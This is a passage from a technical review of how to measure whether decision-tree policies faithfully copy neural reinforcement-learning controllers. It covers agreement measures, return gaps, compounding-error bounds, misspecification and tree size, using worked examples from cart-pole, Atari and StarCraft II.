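An agreement figure depends on the states that go into it. If d(s) is the weight a test gives to each state,

agreement under d = Σₛ d(s) · [1 if R(s) = N(s), otherwise 0]

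Bewley distinguishes three choices for d: the states the network visits, the states the readable policy visits, and states chosen because they matter to the reward or to a particular question.

A third policy for the corridor shows how much the choice of squares matters. It copies the network on every square except square 0, where it moves right. On square 1 it moves left, as the network would, so it shuttles between the two squares until time runs out and earns no reward. Its agreement with the network can correctly be reported as 95% over the whole corridor, 89% on the squares the network visits, 50% on the squares the third policy visits, or 100% on the critical square.

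This policy also shows a weakness in the cost measure. A step to the right from square 0 has a cost of 0 while there is time to come back. If V and Q ignore the clock, as VIPER assumes they can, the policy's total cost is 0 even though it loses all 30 points. If they include the clock, the total cost is 30, all of it from the step that leaves the network too little time to reach the room.

For explaining a network, Bewley takes the states the network itself visits as the obvious default, so other choices need a reason. Dahlin and colleagues tested cart-pole policies on an even grid of 10,000 states, using ten values for each of the four numbers that describe the cart and pole. The grid covered cart positions out to the ends of the track and tilts up to 12 degrees. The researchers point out that good controllers may seldom reach many of these states, which could explain why agreement on the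 grid did not always track the return. A grid is still useful for finding out what the network would do after an unusual disturbance.

The power-grid study, by contrast, recorded only states in which at least one line's load was above 0.85, just below the load of about 0.9 at which the controller intervenes. These states are suitable for testing agreement in emergencies, but they don't show how well the tree matches the network when loads are lower.

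### Difference in return

The simplest way to compare results is to measure the gap between the two average returns, |return(R) − return(N)|. This gap is only 0.5 for "always right", even though the two controllers move in opposite directions.

Averages can hide a second kind of difference. Say that a network keeps the pole up for 200 steps from half of the starting positions and 100 steps from the other half, while a tree does the reverse. Both average 150, so the gap is 0. Dahlin and colleagues use a stricter version that runs both policies from the same m starting states and compares the returns one start at a time:

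error = √( (1/m) Σₛ (V_N(s) − V_R(s))² )

V_N(s) and V_R(s) are the returns of the neural and readable policies from starting state s. In the example, the error is 100, and dividing it by the readable policy's largest return gives 0.5.

Even this version compares only results. In their mountain-car experiment, action agreement predicted a tree's average return better than the error did. Agreement and return are often related in practice, though the corridor shows that they don't have to be. In a car-racing task, Dahlin and colleagues also found that some non-tree controllers with agreement of up to about 60% were practically unusable, while trees with nearly perfect agreement drove as well as the network.

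### Where the policies go

Another approach compares what the policies do over whole episodes. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of steps on which a policy is in state s and takes action a. Bewley discusses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's shares ρ_N and the readable policy's shares ρ_R:

divergence = ½ KL(ρ_N ‖ m) + ½ KL(ρ_R ‖ m), where m = ½(ρ_N + ρ_R)

KL is the divergence introduced above, taken over all state–action pairs. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the policies have no state–action pair in common. Over its first nine moves, "always left" has eight pairs in common with the network and scores 0.11, while the other two policies have none in common with it and score 1.

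| Measure | Always left | Always right | Right on square 0 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all 19 squares | 89% | 5% | 95% |
| Agreement, network's squares | 89% | 0% | 89% |
| Agreement, own squares | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Agreement, critical square | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Divergence, first nine moves | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Return (network: 30) | 0 | 29.5 | 0 |

The divergence shows that the shuttling policy differs from the network, even though the two seemed to match on the squares the network visits. But it also makes "always left" look close to the network, because it doesn't measure how serious a mistake is.

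Bewley argues that a policy with zero divergence would be identical to the network, and so would score perfectly on every other measure. This is true only for states the policies reach, because in states neither visits, both shares are 0 whatever the policies would do there. Bewley also notes that small trees seldom get near zero, and that reducing divergence without reaching zero doesn't reliably improve agreement or return. Divergence is also awkward to calculate. Cart-pole's four continuous numbers almost never repeat exactly, so someone has to group similar states first, and the result depends on the grouping.

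### High agreement with poor play, and the reverse

Experiments with trained networks also show that agreement and return can diverge. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports both for Atari games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted inputs into action probabilities, agreed with a PPO network in 82.9% of states but played noticeably worse. In *Road Runner*, one of the trees outscored its DQN network even though the two agreed in only 54.7% of states.

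The fitting method may partly explain this. It selected one state near the boundary between each pair of actions, which gave 36 training states for the nine actions of *Ms. Pac-Man* and 153 for the eighteen of *Road Runner*. A tree fitted to 153 states has little chance of matching a network throughout a game.

*ReShap* appears to be later work on the same method. It shares two authors and both games with the earlier paper, but fits each readable policy to every state the network visited in 1,000 episodes. The *Road Runner* tree then earned 98.9% of the DQN network's return, so its advantage over the network disappeared. The logistic regression for *Ms. Pac-Man* still earned only 74.1% of the PPO network's return. The networks may differ from the earlier ones, so this isn't a strict replication. The newer tree and formula for the PPO network in *Ms. Pac-Man* involve only four of the nine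 actions. If the earlier network also relied on only a few actions, 82.9% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds.

The clearest case in *ReShap* comes from a lunar-landing task:

| Readable policy for the DQN network | Action agreement | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that agreement and return don't always move together, and they treat return as the main measure. That makes sense for choosing a replacement, since the logistic regression lands far better. But the tree is better for explaining the network, because it matches the network more closely on both measures. Its return is 54.4 percentage points from the network's, compared with 98.4 for the logistic regression. The logistic regression earns about twice what the network does, so it must be doing something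 different.

Percentages of return are also hard to interpret when returns can be negative. A linear regression for the same network scored −1,471.0%. The regression predicted the action's number and rounded it, which makes no sense when 1 means "fire the left engine", 2 "fire the main engine" and 3 "fire the right engine", because a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine.

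### Why measures rank explanations differently

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study this kind of conflict in explanations of single predictions. These explanations give each input a weight or pick out the most important inputs. In their worked example, a model with four on/off inputs gives a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching off one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations using three published criteria:

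| Weights in the explanation | Squared error in predicting those drops (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two inputs stay on (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two inputs go off (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion, and none of these differences comes from a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves three things unspecified: which comparisons to make, what counts as a good result in each, and how to combine the results. An explanation's weights could indicate how much the score would drop, which inputs are enough to support the prediction, or which inputs the prediction depends on. No criterion is correct for every purpose, so people have to justify their choice by what the explanation is for.

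The argument covers explanations of single predictions, but it carries over quite directly to policies. Each test state provides one comparison. The policies may count as agreeing if they choose the same action, if they give it a similar probability, or if the readable policy's choice loses little reward. The results are usually averaged, but an average isn't always the right choice. If a tree matches a cart-pole network in 99% of all states but in only 40% of those just before a fall, an engineer investigating the falls needs the 40% figure.

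Choosing a measure to suit the purpose also carries a risk, because with this many measures available, even a bad readable policy will often do well on one of them, as two of the corridor policies do while earning no reward. Researchers therefore need to choose the measure and the test states before they see the scores.

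## How far can small disagreements carry over a whole episode?

Action agreement measures single decisions, but people often want to know about whole episodes, such as whether the pole falls. If a tree matches the network in 98% of the states the network visits, the two disagree an average of about four times in a 200-step episode. The first disagreement may take the tree to a state the network never visits.

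### The first disagreement

Suppose the tree and the network are both deterministic, so each always takes the same action in a given state. If they start in the same state and face the same random events, such as a gust of wind of the same force at the same step, they pass through the same states until they choose different actions. Their first disagreement must therefore happen in a state that the network visits when it runs on its own.

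Let H, the horizon, be the number of steps in an episode, and let ε₁ be the share of the network's episodes in which the tree would choose a different action at step 1, ε₂ the share at step 2, and so on. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

chance of parting within H steps ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H = Hε

Here ε is the average over the steps, which is 1 minus the action agreement on the network's states.

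In an episode with no disagreement, the pole falls for both policies or for neither. Only episodes in which they part can make a difference, so for any event E,

|chance of E with the network − chance of E with the tree| ≤ Hε

This holds for any physics and any reward. A drone study described later uses such a bound to extend a proof about a tree to a network.

With 98% agreement over 200 steps, the bound Hε is 0.02 × 200 = 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If each step carried an independent 2% chance of disagreement, the tree and the network would agree at every step in only about 1.8% of episodes (0.98²⁰⁰). With 99.9% agreement, the bound is 0.2, so the tree's chance of dropping the pole is within 20 percentage points of the network's.

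| Agreement on the network's states | Hε over 200 steps | Identical episodes if disagreements are independent | Identical episodes in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 | 1.8% | 0% to 98% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 81.9% | 80% to 99.9% |
| 99.995% | 0.01 | 99.0% | 99% to 99.995% |

The ranges in the last column are wide because disagreements are rarely independent. A tree that agrees with the network at 98% of steps might disagree at every step of 2% of the episodes and match it perfectly in the rest, or it might disagree exactly four times in every episode and match it perfectly in none.

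### Counting episodes instead of steps

Anyone with recordings of the network's episodes can avoid this guesswork by counting how many contain at least one disagreement. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation in changed conditions, uses this measure when the student cannot fully copy the expert. If 300 recorded episodes contain no disagreement, the true chance that an episode contains one is probably below 1%.

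Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the network's average return exceeds the tree's by at most the chance of parting times the range of possible returns. They also prove that this chance is the same whichever policy is in control. Action agreement, by contrast, depends on which policy's states are used in the test.

A low chance of diverging from the network guarantees similar results, but a high chance doesn't show that the results differ. All three corridor policies diverge from it in every episode, including "always right", which loses only half a point of reward.

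How much divergence matters also depends on what the tree is used for. An engineer who wants to know why the network pushed left in a particular state only needs the tree to be right in that state. But if the engineer runs the tree in a simulator to predict the network's accidents, the tree's trajectory needs to stay close to the network's for the whole run. Once the trajectories diverge, even comparing the two policies' actions becomes tricky. Bewley criticises a study of a car-following controller for comparing the policies' outputs at the same moments in separate runs. By then the cars are in different situations, so different outputs need not mean that the policies disagree.

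### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, set out the standard result for plain imitation. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, then

loss of return ≤ H²ε

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other comes from the reward that mistake can lose over all the remaining steps.

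A mistake at step 150 of 200 can affect the reward only from that step on, so when disagreements are equally likely at every step, the worst loss is nearer to half of H²ε. For cart-pole with 99.9% agreement, that is about 20 of the 200 steps. In the 500-step version, which is 2.5 times as long, the worst loss is about 125 steps, more than six times as large.

Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen in which errors really do grow this way. A student learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the previous one. During training it always sees the correct previous item, and it errs with probability ε. In use it sees its own last output instead, so one slip can make every later output wrong until a second slip happens to cancel the first. The expected number of mistakes over H steps is

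H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 0.001 and H = 200, this comes to about 17.7 mistakes, compared with the 0.2 expected from the training error. Doubling the episode length to 400 raises the total to about 62.5.

### When mistakes are recoverable

A wrong push on a nearly upright pole tilts it slightly, and the next few pushes put it right. Ross and colleagues capture this with a number u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. They also measure disagreement differently, as ε_R, the share of disagreements in the states the tree itself reaches. The bound becomes

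loss of return ≤ u · H · ε_R

To see why, suppose the tree chooses the actions for the first k steps and the network chooses the rest. Increasing k by one changes which policy makes a single decision, in a state that the tree has reached. If the two policies agree there, nothing changes, and if they disagree, the outcome worsens by at most u. Going from all network (k = 0) to all tree (k = H) takes H such changes.

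With ε_R = 0.001 and H = 200, the loss is at most 0.4 points if no wrong action loses more than 2 points, and at most 40 if a single wrong action can lose all 200. So when mistakes are recoverable, the bound grows in proportion to the horizon rather than its square. Cart-pole has some states where mistakes are recoverable and some critical states where they aren't. Bastani and colleagues point out that the critical states make u, the most a single wrong action can lose, grow with the horizon. For a version of DAgger that weights mistakes by the points lost, they prove a bound that stays proportional to the horizon as long as the student is accurate in the critical states.

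DAgger tries to lower ε_R directly, whereas plain imitation may leave it high. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the students has an ε_R close to the lowest average error that any student of its kind could achieve on the collected states. This guarantee helps less when the student is a small tree, because even the best small tree may have a high error.

DAgger also has a drawback for anyone who wants to use the tree to explain the network. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, warn that some of the added states may never come up when the network is in control, yet they still shape the tree. A tree with room for only ten tests may use three of them to recover from its own mistakes. That is sensible if the tree will replace the network, but it leaves fewer tests for describing what the network normally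 does.

Li and colleagues train the tree only on states the network visits, but change how the tree chooses its tests. Their method adds up how much return each action loses, rather than counting mismatches with the network's actions. They found that this preserved more return than plain imitation and kept the states the tree visits closer to the network's. Used alone, this measure of lost return works only for large trees, because it ignores how a small tree's errors change the states it reaches. For small trees, they therefore add a penalty for every mismatch.

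### What newer theory changes

For years the quadratic bound was a standard argument for DAgger over plain imitation. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the gap comes from the way researchers fit the student. Their student gives a probability to each action, and the fitting makes the teacher's recorded actions as probable as possible instead of counting mismatches. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

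loss of return ≤ 8G · ln(2M/δ) / n

where G is the range of possible returns, M is the number of policies the student could turn out to be, and n is the number of recorded episodes. The horizon doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 episodes, the loss is at most 1.4% of the range with 95% confidence, whether an episode lasts 200 steps or 2,000. In cart-pole the range itself grows with the horizon, so the loss can still grow in proportion to H, but no longer to H².

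They also tested this on trained networks. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss as a share of the teacher's return for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game *Beam Rider*, but they did increase it for a task of closing brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences need a more complex teacher, which is harder to copy.

The result holds only if the M candidates include the teacher itself. Foster and colleagues ensured this by giving each student the same architecture as its teacher. But a tree, even one with three hundred nodes, generally cannot reproduce a neural network everywhere, a problem statisticians call misspecification. If even the best available student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of states, plain imitation can again lose an amount proportional to G · H · ε, however many episodes it learns from.

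Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied this case and found that the fitting may also fail to pick the best student available. Suppose there are two trees to choose from and 1,000 recorded episodes of 200 steps each.

- Tree A disagrees with the network at every step of 10 episodes and nowhere else. Its agreement is 99%, and it parts from the network in 1% of episodes.
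- Tree B disagrees exactly once in every episode. Its agreement is 99.5%, and it parts from the network in all of them.

A method that counts mismatches picks tree B. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up losses step by step, including the online methods in DAgger's family, can end up worse than the best available student by a factor proportional to the horizon. They measure this by the distance between the distributions of whole episodes. Comparing whole episodes avoids the problem in principle, but the method they analyse for doing so takes too much computation to be practical. On short tasks, someone choosing among the trees from a VIPER run could at least rank them by how often they disagree with the network.

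Some experiments support the view that misspecification makes the loss grow with the horizon. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained teachers that saw the full state of simulated walking robots, then trained students that saw only the last few observations. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. After adjusting for episode length and prediction error, they found that the loss grew strongly with the horizon under plain imitation and more weakly under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little growth on similar tasks when the students could match their teachers. These results suggest that misspecification may have a similar effect on trees, though Song and colleagues' students were limited by missing information, while a small tree is usually limited by its size.

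More data cannot fix this. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a student that is bound to make some mistakes has to try things out to learn which ones do the most harm. It may also do better on a different route from the expert's. For example, a network that steers precisely can drive along a cliff edge, but a decision tree that steers less precisely will go over if it copies that route. To replace the network, the tree should take an inland road, but it would then be a poor explanation of what the network does.

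DAgger's advantage also depends on how researchers measure the amount of labelling. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states rather than whole episodes, and proves that a variant of DAgger can then beat plain imitation when mistakes are easy to recover from. Labels are very easy to get when the teacher is a network, so for policy extraction the limits of a small tree probably matter more than the number of labels needed.

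### When actions are continuous

The argument about the first disagreement doesn't work for a controller that chooses an exact force. The tree and the network will differ slightly at nearly every step, so ε is close to 1 and Hε is useless. It then matters whether these small differences shrink or grow over the episode.

Small disagreements die out in a stable system, but in an unstable one they can double at every step, turning an error of 0.001 degrees into more than 1 degree after ten steps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a student's error can grow as fast as 2^H over an episode of H steps, even if it is small on the teacher's states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes errors as milder when actions are discrete. For continuous actions,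 it cites work by Simchowitz and colleagues showing that a better learning procedure alone cannot rule out exponential growth.

One remedy is action chunking, in which the student commits to k actions at a time. If the student fits the teacher well over each whole chunk, the growth factor falls from 2^H to about (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps, chunks of five reduce it from about a million to about 1,300. The 2026 paper shows that choosing each action from an earlier state gives the same reduction.

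### The driving and Mario results

Bewley's cautionary driving example comes from Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*. They recorded 11 simulated cars on five tracks, where each car chose among five levels of acceleration, and fitted trees to 125,000 of the recorded decisions. The trees copied two hand-coded controllers rather than neural networks. One controller was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves, so a tree could copy it exactly. The other used a feedback formula that no finite tree can match exactly, and agreement with it levelled off at about 97.5%. The figure of more than 99.9% that Bewley gave later must therefore refer to the decision-tree controller.

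Bewley and colleagues then let the trees drive for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and counted failures, meaning collisions or stopped traffic. The twofold advantage of medium-sized trees comes from these counts. But the trees copying the first controller averaged only one or two failures per 100 episodes, and counts this small can easily differ by a factor of two by chance. Bewley and colleagues weren't sure why medium-sized trees did better, but suggested that trees with fewer leaves change acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly.

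The low number of failures may be the more informative result. If the tests also used 11 cars, a full episode contained 11,000 decisions, and at 99.9% agreement about 11 of them would differ from the controller's. Hardly any episode would match the controller's decisions throughout, yet nearly all ended without a failure, so most of the disagreements must have been recoverable.

In the Mario example, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) did copy a neural network. They used soft decision trees of fixed depth, in which each node weighs the inputs and assigns a probability to each branch instead of applying one yes-or-no test. According to Bewley, they fitted the trees to states the network itself visited, and going from depth 6 to depth 7 doubled the tree's size without reducing the 30% shortfall in reward.

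Compounding errors could produce this pattern, since larger trees trained on the same kind of states would still not learn to recover. But trees of this form might also be unable to represent what the network does, or the fitting might have failed to find a good one. The reward alone can't separate these explanations, so researchers would need to find the first disagreement in each episode and check whether the tree was doing well just before it. If most of the reward loss comes after that point, training on the states the tree itself reaches should help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly recommends testing imitation on the full task, because a low error on recorded data doesn't guarantee success once the student is in control.

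## Why do the two policies differ, and what does closer agreement cost?

A bigger tree reduces disagreement between a readable policy and its network only if the original tree was too small to represent the network's decision boundaries. It doesn't help if the tree lacks inputs or memory that the network uses, and it may not help if the fitting method failed to find a better copy or optimized for performance rather than agreement.

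### Boundaries that a small tree cannot draw

Suppose a cart-pole network takes only the pole's angle and angular velocity as inputs, both rescaled to between −1 and 1, and pushes the cart right whenever their sum is above 0. On a graph of the two inputs, a diagonal line separates its two actions. An ordinary decision tree compares one input at a time with a cutoff, so its boundaries are all vertical or horizontal, and it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

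If the states are spread evenly over the graph, the single test "angle above 0" disagrees with the network in 25% of them. Two tests bring this down to about 17%:

```
if angle > 1/3: push right
else if velocity > 1/3: push right
else: push left
```

In general, a staircase of n well-placed tests disagrees with the diagonal in 1/(2(n + 1)) of states. Reducing the disagreement to 1% takes 49 tests, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 499. The number of tests grows much faster when the network combines more inputs. If it added up all four of cart-pole's inputs, cutting the disagreement to a tenth of its value would take roughly a thousand times as many tests.

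The formula "push right if angle + velocity > 0" copies this network exactly. A tree with one test does too, if its inputs include the precomputed sum. But real networks usually have curved boundaries, and nobody knows in advance which sums to supply.

A tree can copy a policy exactly if the task has a limited number of states and the tree can grow as large as it needs to. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, tried this on a task in which a robot crosses a 5 × 5 × 5 grid and may disappear in any cell. They copied a mathematically optimal policy, not a neural network. The exact copy needed 68 tests, but a tree of 7 tests that they optimised for return alone performed just as well.

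### Inputs and memory that the tree lacks

The seven numbers that Bastani and colleagues gave their *Pong* tree in place of the screen image left out the opponent's paddle and the score. If the network reacts to where the opponent is, then two screens can look identical to the tree even though the network acts differently in them. Say that among the screens with the same seven numbers, the network moves up in 70% and down in 30%. No tree that uses only those numbers can match it in more than 70% of these cases. The ceiling on agreement is

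average over inputs x of (share of the network's commonest action among states with input x)

This limit on agreement stays the same however many nodes are added, but adding inputs can raise it. In the drone study described later, engineered features increased agreement. One way to look for the problem is to search the recorded states for pairs with nearly the same inputs but different actions.

Missing memory has the same effect. A version of cart-pole might report the pole's angle but not its velocity. A network with memory can tell which way the pole is falling by comparing the current angle with the previous one. A tree that receives only the current angle cannot distinguish an upright pole falling left from one falling right.

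The usual fix is to add recent history to the tree's inputs. The *Pong* tree's inputs include the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes), which require two, three and four successive positions to calculate. Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, warn that their own trees have no short-term memory and may do badly when part of the state is hidden, though they tested only tasks with nothing hidden. If a network uses something it saw hundreds of steps ago, a few recent observations won't be enough, and a long list of past inputs would make the tree much harder to read.

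### Fitting that misses a better copy

Sometimes a small tree could copy the policy exactly, but the fitting method doesn't find it. Suppose a policy pushes right when two inputs have the same sign and left when they have opposite signs. A tree can copy it with three tests, one on the sign of the first input and then one on the sign of the second in each branch. But CART, the standard fitting method, chooses one test at a time. Splitting on either sign leaves both branches half "left" and half "right", with the same Gini score of 0.5 as before. The correct first test improves the score only once the second test follows it, so CART tends to split wherever a chance imbalance in the data gives a slightly better score.

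Vos and Verwer included a task of this kind, with 200 states. VIPER's trees, limited to three tests in a row, scored 0.34 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. Vos and Verwer's own method, OMDT, scored 1.00 with trees of the same depth. Each correct action earned 1 point and each mistake lost 1, so a score of 0.34 means VIPER's trees chose correctly about two thirds of the time. The teacher was always right, so every mistake was also a disagreement with it.

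OMDT avoids the problem by considering the whole tree at once. It writes the task and the tree as one set of linear constraints, some with yes-or-no variables, and a solver searches until it can prove that no better tree of that size exists. This requires a complete list of the states and the probabilities of moving between them. The solver finished its proof within two hours on only 7 of 13 small tasks. On the largest, noughts and crosses with 2,424 states, OMDT's tree scored 0.43 when time ran out, compared with 0.80 for VIPER's.

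A larger model can also copy the network less accurately. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* reports that a tree with 199 nodes chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, did so in 63.3% with 190,628 nodes. A forest made of 100 copies of the small tree would have matched the small tree's score, so size doesn't explain the forest's lower score. The network's action was among the small tree's top three choices in 99.9% of states.

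### Students with the same architecture as their teacher

The clearest evidence that capacity isn't enough for close agreement comes from networks trained to copy other networks. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to reproduce the outputs of a teacher with the same architecture. A perfect copy was possible, because the student could have had the teacher's weights. On the easy task of recognising handwritten digits, students given enough examples agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, agreement was only about 77% for one standard architecture.

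The students failed to match their teacher even on the images they trained on. Agreement on those images was about 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, training still produced a poor copy, but at 37.5% the student reached nearly 100% agreement. They concluded that the student had the capacity to match the teacher, but the training procedure was failing to find the solution.

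They also ran a control that would be useful for policies. They trained some students to copy a different teacher, then measured how well those students agreed with the first teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as well as students trained on it, since good classifiers give the same answer whenever they are both right. Two good cart-pole controllers will likewise agree when the pole is about to fall and only one push can save it. A researcher who reports 90% agreement between a tree and a network could therefore also extract a tree from a separately trained network and measure its agreement with the first network. If that agreement is 88%, most of the 90% reflects the task rather than anything specific to the first network.

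Researchers have since mostly debated why students differ from their teachers and whether it matters. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found that students tend to exaggerate their teacher's confidence or doubt. Where the teacher was unsure of its answer, the student was often even less sure, and in many language tasks the student was even more confident where the teacher was already confident. They trace this to gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Training a student to copy its teacher strengthens that tendency, which can make the student a better classifier but a less exact copy.

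Stanton and colleagues found that closer copies weren't always more accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) qualifies this. When students had less data than their teachers, those that agreed more closely with their teachers also benefited more from copying, though agreement never reached 100%. Other results fit Stanton's finding better. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between agreement and performance in language models. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) found about the same agreement in four pairs of image classifiers, whether or not copying had made the student more accurate.

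Trees fail differently. If no two records pair the same inputs with different actions, a tree of unlimited size can match every recorded action, so its errors show up only in new states. A small tree can't memorise the records, and CART, which chooses one test at a time, may miss the best small tree. In either case, a faithful copy may exist without the researchers having found it.

### Rewarding good play instead of agreement

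VIPER allows disagreement with the network wherever it barely reduces return. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that this defeats the purpose of an explanation. They tested VIPER on small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. In one battle, where two weak units have to cooperate against a strong one, VIPER's rules matched the agent's actions only about 40% of the time.

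Their alternative, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

score = U − η · (N(a|s) − R(a|s))²

U is the discounted return from that point on, N(a|s) and R(a|s) are the probabilities that the network and the readable policy give to action a, and η sets the weight given to agreement. Suppose η is 10 and the network attacks with probability 0.9. A tree that never attacks and has a return of 18 scores 18 − 10 × 0.81 = 9.9. A tree that always attacks and has a return of 17 scores 17 − 10 × 0.01 = 16.9, so FIPE ranks it higher despite its lower return.

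In practice, Liu and colleagues collect games in which the network and the readable policy share control, fit a new policy to the enlarged dataset, and keep it if its total score beats the old one's. They tested this with three marines a side and with eight:

| Method | Agreement, 3 a side | Win rate, 3 a side | Agreement, 8 a side | Win rate, 8 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
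| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the smaller battle, FIPE's tree matched the network much more closely and also won more often. But these results only partly support the diagnosis. VIPER's weights can explain the gap of about six percentage points between VIPER and DAgger, but not the much larger gap between DAgger and FIPE, because DAgger doesn't use them. Something else in FIPE, perhaps the way it chooses which policies to keep, must also have helped.

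In the larger battle, the penalty made little difference. All five policies agreed with the network in 76% to 80% of states, but their win rates ranged from under 1% to almost 79%. Of the two policies with the highest win rates, one looks up similar recorded states and the other separates the actions with a fitted boundary. Neither is a tree, and neither is easy to follow by hand with this many inputs. More data can bring a readable policy close to the network only if the policy is able to represent the network. Liu and colleagues' argument that the penalty shrinks to nothing with enough data, because the readable policy approaches the network, holds only under that condition.

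The objective also affects which states a small tree covers. In another of Vos and Verwer's tasks, the player must cross a slippery 12 × 12 grid without falling into holes. VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's scored 0.68. The original policy often travelled through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its leaves there. When VIPER's tree controlled the player, it never got that far, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. Vos and Verwer regard the leaves on the right as wasted, which is fair if the tree is a replacement. But those leaves are useful to someone trying to understand the original policy, because they cover a region it often visits.

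Researchers who only want a replacement can train a readable policy directly instead of copying the neural one. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) use reinforcement learning to train decision trees that average about 50 nodes. They show that converting a trained network into a tree, a step their method avoids, can lose a lot of performance.

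### The price in size

In 2018, VIPER produced a decision tree that played *Pong* perfectly with 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. Its tree for a running robot had 9,757 nodes and still had a slightly lower return than the network. These are the sizes needed to reach a given return, and a tree that closely matches the network's actions may need more nodes.

Recent trees can be just as large. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 tests per agent at 15 levels deep and about 4,200 at 20. Ringer and Tokic limited their trees to 1,024 leaves, and on two simulated robots the trees achieved only 46% and 56% of their networks' returns. On mountain car, which has two inputs, the trees stopped growing at 340 leaves even with a higher limit, presumably because every leaf by then contained only one action.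 If so, matching every recorded decision took about 340 leaves, although a three-line formula can solve the task.

To get a sense of what these sizes mean for a reader, suppose that someone takes five seconds to read each test:

| Tree | Tests | Time to read each test once |
|---|---|---|
| Grid robot, optimised for return | 7 | 35 seconds |
| Grid robot, exact copy | 68 | 6 minutes |
| Power grid | 99 | 8 minutes |
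| *Pong*, VIPER | 384 | 32 minutes |
| One agent in a team, 15 levels | about 1,800 | 2.5 hours |
| *Pong*, DAgger | 3,983 | 5.5 hours |
| Running robot, VIPER | 4,878 | 6.8 hours |

Reading a test is also much easier than remembering how it combines with hundreds of others.

### When is a tree too large to read?

There is no agreed limit on how large a decision tree can be and still be readable. Vos and Verwer use trees with at most three tests in a row, and so at most eight leaves, but call the exact limit debatable. Marton and colleagues describe their 50-node trees as small and interpretable, and say that trees of about 1,000 nodes are better suited to automatic verification than to reading.

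The answer also depends on what the reader wants to do. Simulatability is how well a person can work out a policy's actions by following its written form. In a tree with 1,800 tests and 15 levels, working out one action takes at most 15 tests, or 75 seconds at the pace above. Someone who wants to know whether the agent ever flies towards the boundary may have to go through all 1,800. The multi-agent paper instead summarises the tests by input. For example, 18% of them concern the distance to the nearest target and 9% the distance to the boundary. These percentages show which inputs are tested often, but not what the agent does near the boundary.

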